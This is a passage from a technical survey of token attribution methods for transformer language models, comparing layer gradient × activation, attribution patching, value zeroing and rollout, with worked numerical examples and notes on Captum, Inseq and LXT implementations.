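| 2 | (1, 1) | (0.3, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.2) | 0.5 | 0.36 |

Token 1 is irrelevant and token 2 matters according to the sum, but the norm scores token 1 almost four times as high as token 2. Token 1's first entry raises the output by 1 and its second entry lowers it by 1, so zeroing the whole vector would, to first order, change nothing. The norm measures the size of these separate effects without letting them cancel.

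Only the sum has the Taylor interpretation. The norm loses the sign, so it doesn't show whether a token supports or opposes the prediction. The norm also depends on the choice of coordinate axes. Token 1's activation and gradient are at right angles, so rotating the axes to align the first one with the activation gives an activation of (2.24, 0) and a gradient of (0, 1.12). The elementwise product becomes (0, 0) and the norm drops from 1.41 to 0, although the relation between hidden state and output is unchanged. The sum is 0 in both cases. The sum is therefore the better default for measuring what a token's hidden state contributes to an output.

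Published work uses both reductions and others. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) lists three common ways to get one score per word: the L2 norm of the gradient, the sum of its entries, and the dot product of gradient and embedding. The review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) takes the absolute value of the dot product, which lets positive and negative terms cancel but discards the sign of the result. In *Inseq*, Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023) used the L2 norm for every gradient method, including input × gradient, in a study of gender bias in translation.

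Nourbakhsh and colleagues also use the L2 norm, so their results for layer gradient × activation apply to the norm version. They report that the norm always worked better than averaging the entries. An average is the sum divided by $d$, and this constant cancels when they rescale the scores for each target word to run from 0 to 1, so their finding also favours the norm over the sum. However, they judged the scores by how much they helped another model to translate, so the finding does not show that the norm is closer to the effect of zeroing a hidden state.

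The reduction also affects words that the tokenizer has split. If each piece's score is a sum over dimensions, adding the scores of two pieces gives the first-order estimate of the effect of zeroing both at once. Norms don't add this way, so with norms the score of a split word depends on how the software merges its pieces.

### Choosing the output

A gradient map depends on the output it explains. For a language model, the obvious candidates are the predicted word's logit and its probability. They can give different scores, because the softmax makes every word's probability depend on all the logits. With $z_v$ for the logit of word $v$ and $p_v$ for its probability, the gradient of the probability of word $t$ is

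$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial x} = p_t \Big( \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x} - \sum_v p_v \frac{\partial z_v}{\partial x} \Big)$$

The gradient of the probability $p_t$ is small when the model is confident. In a choice between two words, it equals $p_t(1 - p_t)$ times the gradient of the logit difference. That factor is 0.25 when the probability is 50% and 0.0099 when it is 99%, so with the same logit gradients, the scores are about 25 times smaller at 99% than at 50%. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend using the value before the final softmax to avoid this shrinkage.

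When the target is a single logit, a token that raises the logits of all words equally gets a high score, even though it leaves every probability unchanged. Shrikumar and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the average weight across all classes.

The difference between two logits avoids both problems. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two words' probabilities, so anything that raises both logits equally cancels out. Unlike the gradient of a probability, its gradient does not shrink because the model is confident. Using this difference as the output gives contrastive attribution, which explains why the model predicted one word rather than another.

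Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, illustrate it with the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary gradient × input usually gives the highest score to the word just before the prediction, here "from". That word matters because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it does not explain why the verb is "barking". When they explained "barking" against "crying", "dog" stood out as the word favouring "barking". Against "walking", it was "stop". With $y_t$ for the predicted word, $y_f$ for the alternative (the foil) and $q$ for the model's output, their score for input token $i$ is

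$$S^*(x_i) = \nabla_{x_i}\big( q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x) \big) \cdot x_i$$

The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, so the contrastive score equals the ordinary score for the predicted word minus the ordinary score for the foil. If the predicted word is "barking" and the foil is "crying", "from" might score 3.0 for "barking" and 2.9 for "crying", while "dog" scores 1.2 and 0.2. Ordinary attribution for "barking" ranks "from" first, but contrastive attribution ranks "dog" first, because "dog" scores 1.0 and "from" scores 0.1. The subtraction works only for summed scores, so with the L2 norm, users have to run the backward pass on the difference itself.

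Yin and Neubig tested whether contrastive scores identify the context word that determines the correct grammatical form. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", that word is "teenagers", which rules out "herself". On 12 sets of such sentence pairs, contrastive scores matched the expected words better overall than ordinary scores in both GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. Ordinary scores did not always beat random ones. For most of the methods they tested, the advantage of contrastive scores grew with the distance between the expected word and the prediction. Because the expected words came from linguistic rules, these results are evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

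The same target works at hidden layers. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) studies errors of current language models by subtracting the logit of an alternative from that of the wrong word, then attributing the difference to the input embeddings and the hidden states across layers. It uses a variant of LRP instead of the plain gradient.

Other outputs suit other purposes. Sarti and colleagues list the entropy of the predicted distribution, which measures the model's uncertainty, and the KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) introduces gradient-based scores for a single logit, the whole predicted distribution, and its effective temperature, another measure of uncertainty. In tests that removed tokens, the scores for the whole distribution and for temperature beat established gradient methods in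 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. These tests compared whole methods, so the choice of output may not explain all of the gain.

### What it costs

Backpropagation computes the gradient at every layer as it runs from the output towards the input, so one forward and one backward pass provide scores for every token at every layer. In the film review timings in the previous section, input × gradient took about twice as long as attention weights, which is consistent with adding a backward pass. Layer gradient × activation should take about as long as input × gradient, since the extra multiplications are trivial.

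These passes cover only one output, so explaining each word of a 50-word answer takes 50 backward passes, and each new foil needs its own gradient. Memory is the tighter limit for large models, because backpropagation needs the intermediate results of the forward pass. *Latent Feature Attribution*, a code example from LXT, a library for LRP on transformers, reduces memory use on Llama 3.1 8B by turning off gradients for the model's parameters and recomputing intermediate results during the backward pass. The recomputation adds about one forward pass.

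### Implementations in Captum and Inseq

Captum's class for the method returns the elementwise product at full size, so users choose the reduction themselves. It accepts one layer or a list of layers. Captum's *Layer Attribution* documents the options that determine what the scores mean:

- `target` selects the output. A language model returns one logit per position and vocabulary word, so the target is a pair: a position and a word.
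- `attribute_to_layer_input` decides whether the product uses the vector that enters the layer or the one that leaves it. The default is the layer's output.
- `multiply_by_inputs` is on by default. Turning it off returns the gradient alone.

For a whole transformer layer, choosing between input and output only shifts the result by one layer, since the output of layer 5 is the input of layer 6. The choice matters more for a component inside a layer. The output of a feed-forward network is only what the network adds to the residual path, so gradient × activation there estimates the effect of removing that addition while keeping the rest of the token's hidden state.

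Inseq wraps Captum's class under the name `layer_gradient_x_activation` and leaves the input-or-output option at its default. Inseq's default target layer is the embedding layer, so a user who doesn't name a layer gets input × gradient, which isn't clear from the method's name. The description in the code also mislabels the class as "Layer Integrated Gradients", though the code uses Captum's gradient × activation.

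Inseq's *Locating Factual Knowledge in GPT-2* applies the method with a contrastive target, comparing a true and a false completion of prompts such as "The capital of Spain is" (Madrid against Paris) at each of the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL. The example runs a separate attribution for every layer, although one backward pass would give all 48 gradients. It ran on a graphics card with 6 GB of memory, with weights stored at 8-bit precision.

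LXT's example computes attributions for every layer from a single backward pass. It stores each layer's output and gradient, multiplies them and sums the result per token. But the library first replaces parts of the backward pass. LXT's page on its input × gradient framework explains that, at the SiLU function, the library uses the function's output divided by its input instead of the slope. At an input of 2, that ratio is 0.88, and multiplying it by the input gives 1.76, the function's output. Code that multiplies activations by gradients can therefore implement a method other than plain layer gradient × activation if the library has changed the gradient.

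### Attribution patching

Researchers who study a model's internal components use a close relative called attribution patching. It approximates activation patching, which runs the model on one input, replaces one component's activation with its value from a second input, and measures the change in output. The two inputs usually differ in one controlled respect, such as a name. For activations $a$ and $a'$ on the two inputs, attribution patching estimates the change as

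$$F(a') - F(a) \approx g \cdot (a' - a)$$

with the gradient $g$ taken at $a$. Setting $a' = 0$ gives $-g \cdot a$, which is the summed layer gradient × activation score with its sign reversed. The sign differs because attribution patching estimates the change on replacement, and the summed score estimates what the hidden state contributed.

A token's score can change a lot with the comparison point. In the reduction example, token 2 scores 0.5 against zero. If its activation on a second input is (0.9, 1.1) instead of (1, 1), the difference is (−0.1, 0.1) and attribution patching gives −0.01. The hidden state supports the output, but the part of it that differs between the two inputs contributes almost nothing to that support.

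Using a second input requires two forward passes and one backward pass, according to *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), while gradient × activation requires one of each. Users also need a suitable second input for every text they study. The advantage is that the replacement is an activation the model actually produces. *AtP* (2024) defines its interventions in a way that rules out zeroing, because the component's value may never be zero. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) combines the two approaches by applying integrated gradients to an internal activation. It always uses zero for the second activation, but averages the gradient over 10 points between zero and the actual value instead of taking it at one end.

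Because attribution patching relies on the same linear approximation, studies of its accuracy also bear on layer gradient × activation. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, split its error into a curvature term and a remainder. With $\delta = a' - a$ and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of $F$,

$$F(a + \delta) - F(a) - g \cdot \delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

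where the remainder $\Phi$ grows with the cube of the length of $\delta$. They found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the change, and very little from the nonlinearity at the patched component. Curvature measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times the component's own curvature, with almost no correlation between the two. Calculating the curvature term takes one additional backward pass. Dividing its size by that of the original estimate gives a warning sign: near zero, the estimate is probably sound, and near one, the error may be as large as the estimate itself.

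For layer gradient × activation, $\delta$ is the negative of the whole hidden state. That is usually a much larger step than the difference between two nearly identical inputs, and the curvature term grows with the square of the step. Errors measured for attribution patching are therefore more likely to understate than overstate those of gradient × activation, though none of these studies tested zeroed hidden states directly.

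The measured errors vary widely between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with real patching in two robot-control models and found a correlation of 0.946 in GR00T N1.7. In π0.5, the correlation was only 0.097, even after excluding changes to direction words, for which attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect and real patching found a negative one. Errors can also be concentrated in a few parts of a model. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2. After scoring all tokens with one backward pass, a user can therefore check the estimates with little extra compute by zeroing the few hidden states that matter most to the conclusion, rerunning the later layers, and comparing the real change in output with the estimate.

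## What a score at one layer measures, and how layer scores are combined

Value zeroing and layer gradient × activation can rank tokens in opposite orders at the same layer of the same model without either being wrong. Value zeroing at layer $\ell$ measures how much position $j$ contributes to token $i$'s representation within that layer. Gradient × activation after layer $\ell$ estimates how much the model's output depends on position $j$'s hidden state through the remaining layers.

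The chain rule shows how the two are related. Write $J_{ij}^{(\ell)}$ for the matrix of derivatives of position $i$'s state after layer $\ell$ with respect to position $j$'s state before it. Backpropagation then computes

$$g_j^{(\ell-1)} = \sum_i g_i^{(\ell)} J_{ij}^{(\ell)}$$

The factor $J_{ij}^{(\ell)}$ describes one layer's transfer from $j$ to $i$. Value zeroing measures the part of this transfer that travels through the value vector, using removal instead of derivatives. The factor $g_i^{(\ell)}$ describes how much the output depends on position $i$ afterwards. Value zeroing omits this factor, so a transfer can score highly even if nothing later uses it. Gradient × activation includes it but sums over all receiving positions and all later layers, so it cannot show where the model picked up the information.

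A toy model has three layers, two positions and a single number as each hidden state. The cue word's number starts at 4 and the predicting position's at 1. Layers 1 and 3 change nothing, and layer 2 adds half of the cue's number to the predicting position's. The output is the predicting position's final number, 3.

| | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation after the layer, cue | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
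| Gradient × activation after the layer, predicting position | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Change at the predicting position when the cue's value is zero | n/a | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The cue's gradient score drops to zero in the layer where value zeroing peaks, because the output no longer depends on the cue's own state once the predicting position holds the cue's information. The cue's gradient score should therefore fall with depth as the predicting position becomes more informative. This explains the negative correlation between gradient scores and probing accuracy that *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* reports.

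### The last layer

A decoder-only model with $L$ layers computes its next-word logits from the final hidden state of the predicting position $t$ alone:

$$F = f\big(x_t^{(L)}\big), \qquad \text{so} \qquad g_j^{(L)} = 0 \ \text{ for every } j \neq t$$

Here $f$ stands for the final normalization and the output weights. After the last layer, position $t$ gets the whole score and every other position scores zero, whatever the text. Likewise, the whole score goes to the position being filled in for a masked language model, and to the summary token for a classifier that reads only that token. Cheng et al. (2025) describe the same effect in image transformers, where only a class token feeds the final classifier, so the other tokens in the last layer get no gradient and training cannot adjust what that layer does with them.

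Words with zero scores may still have been important, because their information had already reached position $t$ by another route. Attributing to the last layer's input instead of its output makes the scores informative again, because the last attention step still uses every $x_j^{(L-1)}$ that the mask allows. Value zeroing in the last layer is also applied to that step, so row $t$ of its matrix stays informative. The other rows describe final states that this prediction does not use.

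An encoder-decoder model doesn't have this problem at the end of its encoder. Cross-attention in every decoder layer reads the final encoder state of every source position, so all of these states can have nonzero gradients. Nourbakhsh and colleagues could therefore take their translation scores from the last encoder layer. In the last decoder layer, each target word again depends on one position, so the gradients at the other positions are zero. Models that average the final states of all positions also avoid the problem, because each state directly affects the output. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) study such a model in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, a transformer that predicts age from metabolic measurements.

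### The two methods side by side

| | Value zeroing | Layer gradient × activation |
|---|---|---|
| What it removes | Token $j$'s value vectors in one layer | Token $j$'s whole hidden state after one layer, including its later use in queries, keys and the residual path |
| Where it measures the effect | Position $i$'s state after the same layer | A chosen output of the model, such as a logit |
| Exact or linear | Recomputes the layer exactly | First-order estimate |
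| Signed | No | Yes with the sum, no with the L2 norm |
| Tied to a prediction | No | Yes |
| Result per layer | A matrix of token pairs | One score per position |
| Cost for $n$ tokens | Roughly $n$ extra passes for full matrices, less than one for a single target row | One forward and one backward pass per output, covering all layers |

Huang and Chan add that attribution methods differ in the scale and density of their scores, which can affect tests of faithfulness. The two methods here differ greatly. Value zeroing gives positive shares that often concentrate on a few tokens, while summed gradient scores can be negative and have no fixed total.

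*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) took gradients of a hidden state, rather than the model's output, with respect to the input embeddings, a method it called Hidden Token Attribution. Modarressi and colleagues applied this method between adjacent layers and multiplied the gradient by the layer's input. The result is a gradient-based counterpart of value zeroing, except that it also counts changes in the attention weights. It was slow because every entry of every receiving state needs its own gradient. Maps for 256 sentences took about two hours, compared with five seconds for all of their attention-based and norm-based maps together.

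### Does a hidden state still stand for its word?

Both methods score positions, so a score at position $j$ can be read as a score for word $j$ only if the hidden state there still represents that word. Attention mixes information from other words into that hidden state at every layer, so this reading becomes less reliable with depth.

Brunner and colleagues tested whether hidden states in BERT-base can be matched to their input tokens. They ran 408 texts (21,723 tokens) through the model and trained a map from hidden states to input embeddings. A token counted as identified if its mapped state was closer to that token's embedding than to any other in the same text. A linear map identified 93% of tokens from the last layer. The texts averaged 58 tokens, so guessing would succeed about 2% of the time. Even without a trained map, hidden states stayed close to their own tokens' embeddings up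 to layer 4, after which the identification rate fell steadily.

They then used Hidden Token Attribution to estimate how much each input word contributed to each hidden state. The median contribution of a position's own word was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another word contributed more than the position's own word in 30% of cases. They computed these shares from gradients without multiplying by the embeddings, so the shares measure sensitivity and ignore the size of the input.

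The two results are compatible because a state can consist mostly of context and still be easy to identify. Picking the right word out of 58 candidates requires only a recognizable trace of that word, and a tenth of the total is about six times an equal share.

Later work makes the identification result much stronger for decoder-only models. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that transformer language models map different texts to different sequences of hidden states. They found no two texts with the same hidden states in billions of comparisons on six models, and built an algorithm that reconstructs the exact input text from hidden activations. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) adds that the proof's conditions hold for GPT-2, so only one input text matches a given set of its last-layer states, though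 computing that text efficiently is hard.

This result does not justify attributing a position's deep-layer score to the word at that position. Two texts count as different if their hidden states differ at all, and the result does not establish how much of position $j$'s state comes from word $j$. In a review that contains "not good", the state at "good" may include the negation after a few layers. A high score for that position in layer 8, from either method, could then be partly or wholly due to "not". In a decoder, position $j$'s state at least contains information only from words up to position $j$.

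### Averaging layers or choosing one

Most users want one score per input word. Gradient × activation can provide this at the embedding layer, where the embeddings have not yet mixed and the gradient has been propagated back through every layer. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* uses the embedding layer for the same reason when computing a single set of gradient scores for the whole model.

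Averaging gradient scores over layers is a poor substitute. In the toy model, the average over the four columns is 1 for the cue and 2 for the predicting position, although the cue supplied 2 of the 3 units in the output. In later layers, the scores shift toward the predicting position, and averaging treats that shift as evidence about the input.

Value zeroing has no equivalent of the embedding layer. Positions represent words at the input of layer 1, but that layer's scores cover only the first step of mixing. From layer 2 onwards, the scores cover later steps, but they refer to mixtures of information from several words. Averaging the matrices across layers therefore adds up scores for position $j$ that refer to a different mixture at each layer. Brunner and colleagues criticize studies of attention weights for adding up layers in this way.

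Some studies keep the layers separate and combine positions instead. *Listening or Reading?* (2025) examines a model that transcribes speech before translating it. The paper sums Inseq's value zeroing scores over three regions (the speech, the transcription and the words already translated), averages over output words, and follows each region's share from layer to layer. Mixing within a region doesn't distort these totals, but mixing between regions does. If the transcription's states have absorbed information from the audio, the transcription can have a large share even when the model relies heavily on the speech indirectly.

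### Rollout

Rollout tries to account for earlier mixing. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced it for attention weights. It treats entry $(i, j)$ of a layer's matrix $M^{(\ell)}$ as the share of position $i$'s new state that comes from position $j$'s old one, and multiplies the matrices:

$$R = M^{(L)} M^{(L-1)} \cdots M^{(1)}$$

Row $i$ of $R$ then estimates how position $i$'s final state divides among the input words. With two layers and two tokens, for example:

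$$M^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.6 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad M^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}, \quad R = M^{(2)} M^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.70 & 0.30 \\ 0.62 & 0.38 \end{pmatrix}$$

In layer 2, position 2 takes only 10% from position 1, but 60% of what position 2 already held came from word 1. Word 1 reaches the final state of position 2 by two routes. The route through position 1 contributes $0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.08$ and the route through position 2 contributes $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$, for a total of 0.62. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) writes out the same sum over routes for a three-token case. Word 1's share for position 2 is 10% by the last layer alone, 35% by the average of the two layers and 62% by rollout, so word 1 ranks first only under rollout.

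Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the shares as the capacities of pipes and finds the largest flow that can pass from a final state back to an input word. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, position 2 gets a flow of 0.7 for word 1 ($0.1 + 0.6$) and 0.5 for word 2 ($0.1 + 0.4$). The ranking is the same as with rollout, but the scores are closer together and do not sum to one.

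"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" tests attention rollout and attention flow on a six-layer encoder trained to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural. It compares their scores with the change in the probability of the correct answer when each input word is replaced with a placeholder. In the final layer, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for attention weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. On a DistilBERT sentiment model, where the scores were compared with input gradients instead, the correlations were 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14, a much smaller improvement.

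### What rollout assumes

Multiplying the layers' score matrices, as rollout does, assumes that a position passes on its contents in the proportions in which it holds them. If 60% of a state comes from word 1, rollout credits word 1 with 60% of whatever later positions take from that state. But a value vector can carry some of a state's information and drop the rest. Value zeroing uses the actual value vectors to score each layer, but multiplying its matrices across layers reintroduces the assumption of proportionality.

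The residual connection needs an assumption of its own, because attention weights do not include what a position keeps of its own state. Abnar and Zuidema add an identity matrix and rescale:

$$\hat{M}^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2} M^{(\ell)} + \tfrac{1}{2} I$$

This gives the residual path and the attention output equal weight in every layer, which *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* calls unjustified. The weighting can change which word ranks first. If the matrices in the example are attention weights, adding the identity lowers word 1's share for position 2 from 62% to 33%, and word 2 ranks first instead.

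In the sentiment comparison by Modarressi and colleagues, rolled-out attention weights had a correlation of −0.24 with the gradient-based attribution when the residual share was fixed at one half, and 0.19 when it was estimated for each token. Norms had a correlation of 0.48 using the fixed half and 0.73 using the actual residual vector. The correlations ranked in the same order on natural language inference and hate speech detection.

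In decoders, the fixed half causes a further distortion. The first token can attend only to itself, while every later token can also attend to earlier ones, so each multiplication tends to move weight towards the start of the text. If the second token takes half its attention output from the first token in every layer, it keeps three-quarters of its own share at each step once the identity is added. Its share therefore falls to 3.2% after 12 layers and 0.003% after 36. Abnar and Zuidema tested only encoders and warned that rollout would be biased towards early tokens in decoders unless users corrected for how many tokens each position can attend to.

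Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, measured this bias in ten language models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They compared rollout's distribution of weight over positions with one obtained from gradients. The gap between the two is the average distance that weight would have to move to turn one into the other, as a fraction of the text's length. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the gap averaged 0.62 without a residual term, 0.60 with the fixed half, and 0.09 when they estimated the residual's weight in each layer from the lengths of the vectors. For some models, the matrices already included the value and output projections, and the fixed half failed there too. These results are averages over many texts, so they validate how rollout treats position, not which words it scores highly in a particular sentence.

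Multiplication also makes the rows more alike. In the two-token example, the rows of $M^{(2)}$ assign word 1 shares of 0.5 and 0.1, but the rows of $R$ assign it 0.70 and 0.62. Biccari and colleagues measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest sum of absolute differences between two rows. It is 0.2 for $M^{(1)}$, 0.4 for $M^{(2)}$ and 0.08 for $R$. When the coefficient is near zero, rollout gives almost the same attribution for every receiving token. The coefficient fell with depth in their trained models. They point out that this convergence is not in itself evidence that the model has learned anything, since multiplying the matrices can produce it.

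Plain averaging can therefore outperform rollout. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, compared the two methods for attention weights on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They deleted the highest-scoring tokens in one test and all the other tokens in a second, then rated each method by how much more of the correct answer's probability remained in the second test than in the first. Averaged attention got 19.2 on factual prompts, 72.4 on reading comprehension and 11.5 on film reviews. Rollout got 2.5, 28.9 and 7.1, and on factual prompts it did worse than assigning tokens random scores, which got 8.6.

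### Value zeroing in rollout

Rollout with value zeroing uses each layer's normalized score matrix $S$ as $M^{(\ell)}$. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* combines its layers by rollout but does not specify whether it adds an identity matrix. Modarressi and colleagues' rule is to multiply the matrices as they are if the scores already include the residual connection, and to add the fixed half otherwise.

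Value zeroing fits neither case well. It keeps the residual connection when it recomputes the layer, but no entry of its matrix, including those on the diagonal, measures how much the connection carried. In the worked example for value zeroing, token B received 99.1% of the row even though the residual path supplied the longest vector in the sum. Multiplying such a matrix without an identity term treats token $i$'s new state as almost entirely B's and discards nearly all of $i$'s previous state. Adding the fixed half avoids this but sets the residual's share to an arbitrary value.

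Rollout still needs a residual term even though, as Mohebbi and colleagues argue, the residual vector already contains context. Its identity term passes on that context in the proportions that earlier layers gave it. Estimating the residual's weight for each layer, as Herasimchyk and colleagues do, would be the natural fix, though they did not test it on value zeroing.

Gradient scores need none of these assumptions. Like rollout, backpropagation sums over all routes through the network, but it uses the actual derivatives at each step instead of shares. Comparisons of the two methods at the input level therefore compare value zeroing plus rollout with gradients alone, and value zeroing may do poorly there because of how rollout combined the layers.

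## Where value zeroing misstates a token's importance

Value zeroing recomputes a layer exactly, so its errors come from what the intervention leaves unchanged, what it substitutes for the value vector, and how the method measures the result, rather than from approximation. The problems with attention, duplicate tokens and the distance measure can be derived from the method's definition. The objections to using zero as a baseline and to stopping at a single layer rest mainly on experiments that ablated (removed or replaced) whole layers, attention heads or neurons, so applying those results to one token's value vector is an inference.

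### Tokens that redirect attention

In the prompt "Anna has the red key and Ben has the blue key. The blue key belongs to", the second "blue" determines that the answer is "Ben". A model could copy information from "blue" to the last position in one layer, then use it in a later layer to form a query that matches the attention key at "Ben" better than the one at "Anna". In the later layer, value zeroing assigns a high score to "Ben" and a score near zero to "blue", because "blue" changed the attention weights there rather than the value vectors being summed.

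The earlier layer's scores include the transfer from "blue", but they don't reflect its effect on the later layer. Suppose the last position's state is (1, 0) without the transfer and (1, 0.1) with it, a cosine distance of 0.005. If the later layer's query matrix multiplies the second entry by 20, and the keys of "Ben" and "Anna" are +1 and −1 on that entry, the query-key products are 2 and −2. "Ben" then gets 98% of the attention that the two names share, compared with 50% without the transfer. Another token that turned the state by 20 degrees in the earlier layer would score 12 times as high as "blue", even if it had no effect on the query.

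Value zeroing can also miss a token's influence through its key. A separator token with a tiny value vector may receive most of the attention weight, which keeps the other tokens' contributions small, yet score close to zero.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* deliberately accepts this limit to isolate the content that a token supplies. The score is misleading only if readers take it as a measure of the token's whole influence.

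Huang and Chan provide indirect evidence on how much this matters in practice. They randomly zeroed input embeddings, with a higher probability for high-scoring tokens, and measured how far the model's next-word distribution shifted. In one version, the model recomputed its attention for the altered text, and in the other, it reused the original attention weights. If missed routing were the main weakness of value zeroing, its scores should do better with frozen attention.

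In one of the two models tested, value zeroing did better relative to random scores when attention was frozen. Averaged over five datasets, it scored 0.766 with free attention, slightly below the 0.779 for random scores. With frozen attention it scored 0.532 against 0.466, the best of nine methods. The other model showed no such gain (0.516 against 0.499 with free attention, and 0.609 against 0.602 with frozen attention). Even in the first model, the result depends heavily on BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions. Without it, value zeroing also beats random scores with free attention, by 0.568 to 0.502. Value zeroing's blind spot follows from its definition, but these results don't establish how often it changes a ranking.

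### Tokens that duplicate each other

Removing one token at a time understates tokens that supply the same information. Suppose the residual path carries (0, 1) and each of several identical tokens adds (1, 0):

| Identical tokens | Output | Distance after zeroing one | Distance after zeroing all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 0.293 | 0.293 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | 0.051 | 0.553 |
| 3 | (3, 1) | 0.010 | 0.684 |

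With two copies of the token, zeroing both moves the output almost 11 times as far as zeroing either one alone. Adding the second copy also cuts the first token's score to about a sixth, although the first token still adds exactly the same vector.

Repeating the cue can change the ranking of tokens as well as the size of their scores. Suppose half of the (0, 1) comes from an unrelated token instead of the residual path. With two copies of the cue, the unrelated token's distance is 0.024, below the 0.051 for each copy. With three copies, its distance is 0.012, above the 0.010 for each copy, so it outranks every copy even though the copies together supply most of the output.

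Part of the understatement comes from the distance measure. The vectors in this example add up, so zeroing one of two copies gives a Euclidean distance of 1 and zeroing both gives 2, with no understatement. If a normalization first scales the outputs to length one, the distances are 0.32 and 1.05, so some understatement returns. Switching to Euclidean distance therefore helps most in pre-norm layers, which don't normalize their output. It can't help where the feed-forward network responds to either token alone and its response changes little when the second is added.

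Real text contains many such duplicates. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi, 2024) applied value zeroing to Wikipedia biographies with two to six words that indicate the person's gender, such as "actress" or "her". BERT and GPT-2 had to predict the final pronoun. Value zeroing gave the largest scores to the earliest cues in BERT and to the latest ones in GPT-2.

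Amirzadeh and colleagues zeroed one token at a time, so their scores compare the cues with each other but can't establish how much the cues contributed together. Their experiment therefore doesn't test whether value zeroing understates the cues' importance, which remains an inference from the method's definition. Testing this would take little compute for one target position and a known group of cues, because zeroing the whole group requires only one more recomputation per layer. Testing every pair of tokens in a 20-token sentence would require 190 recomputations per layer.

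### Movement that does not affect the prediction

Value zeroing is unsigned and not tied to any prediction, so it can rank an irrelevant token above one that determines the answer. In the next example, the residual path carries (1, 0), three tokens add to it, and the first entry of the output is the logit difference between two candidate words.

| Token | Vector added | Output after zeroing | Cosine distance | Token's effect on the logit difference |
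|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.293 | 0 |
| B | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 1) | 0.051 | +0.5 |
| C | (−0.5, 0) | (1.5, 1) | 0.019 | −0.5 |

Token A has by far the highest score but no effect on the choice of word. B and C have equal and opposite effects, but both scores are positive, and B's is more than twice C's.

In a real model, the second entry might still matter through later layers, but the score can't show whether it does. Amirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their results.

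They addressed it with value patching, which applies activation patching to value vectors. For each biography they made a second version with every gender cue reversed. They then ran the original text with one token's value vector in one layer taken from the second version. If $p_t$ is the original probability of the correct pronoun and $p_t^{\neg j}$ its probability after the replacement, the score is

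$$p_t - p_t^{\neg j}$$

Unlike value zeroing, this measure is signed and tied to a prediction. It keeps the attention weights in the altered layer fixed, for the same reason value zeroing does.

Value zeroing and patching mostly agreed, with both favouring early cues in BERT and late cues in GPT-2. The exception was GPT-2 on texts with only two cues, the person's first name and last name. Value zeroing favoured the last name, but patching the first name lowered the pronoun's probability more. Amirzadeh and colleagues note that a last name doesn't indicate gender unless the model has memorized the person. The disagreement is direct evidence that value zeroing can give a high score to a token that matters less to the prediction.

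The agreement elsewhere is weaker support than it looks, because both methods change one token at a time and so can understate duplicated cues. The replacement value vectors also come from a text in which every cue was reversed. In GPT-2, a late cue's vector can therefore carry reversed information from all the earlier cues, which would raise its patching score in deeper layers. The original vectors also accumulate information from earlier cues, which could partly explain why value zeroing scores late cues higher.

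### Changes of length

Cosine distance ignores vector length, so a change in the output from (3, 0) to (2, 0) scores zero. Whether this is a mistake depends on where the layer normalizes.

In a post-norm layer, a score of zero is usually correct for a token whose removal only shortens the vector entering a normalization, because the normalization restores the length and nothing afterwards changes.

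In a pre-norm layer, the shorter vector continues along the residual path. The next attention step reads a normalized copy, so it may add the same vector to either state, but this turns the shorter state more. Adding (0, 1) turns (3, 0) by 18 degrees and (2, 0) by 27 degrees. The two states therefore end up pointing in different directions, even though value zeroing scored the token as irrelevant.

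Rushing and Nanda (2024) found in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that such changes are common when they ablated attention heads. They measured the length of the final hidden state before and after ablating one head of Pythia-160M, a small pre-norm decoder, on the 2% of tokens where the head most supported the correct next word. The state became shorter on all of these tokens when they set the head's output to zero, on 98.75% when they replaced it with the head's average output, and on 90.66% when they replaced it with the head's output from unrelated text.

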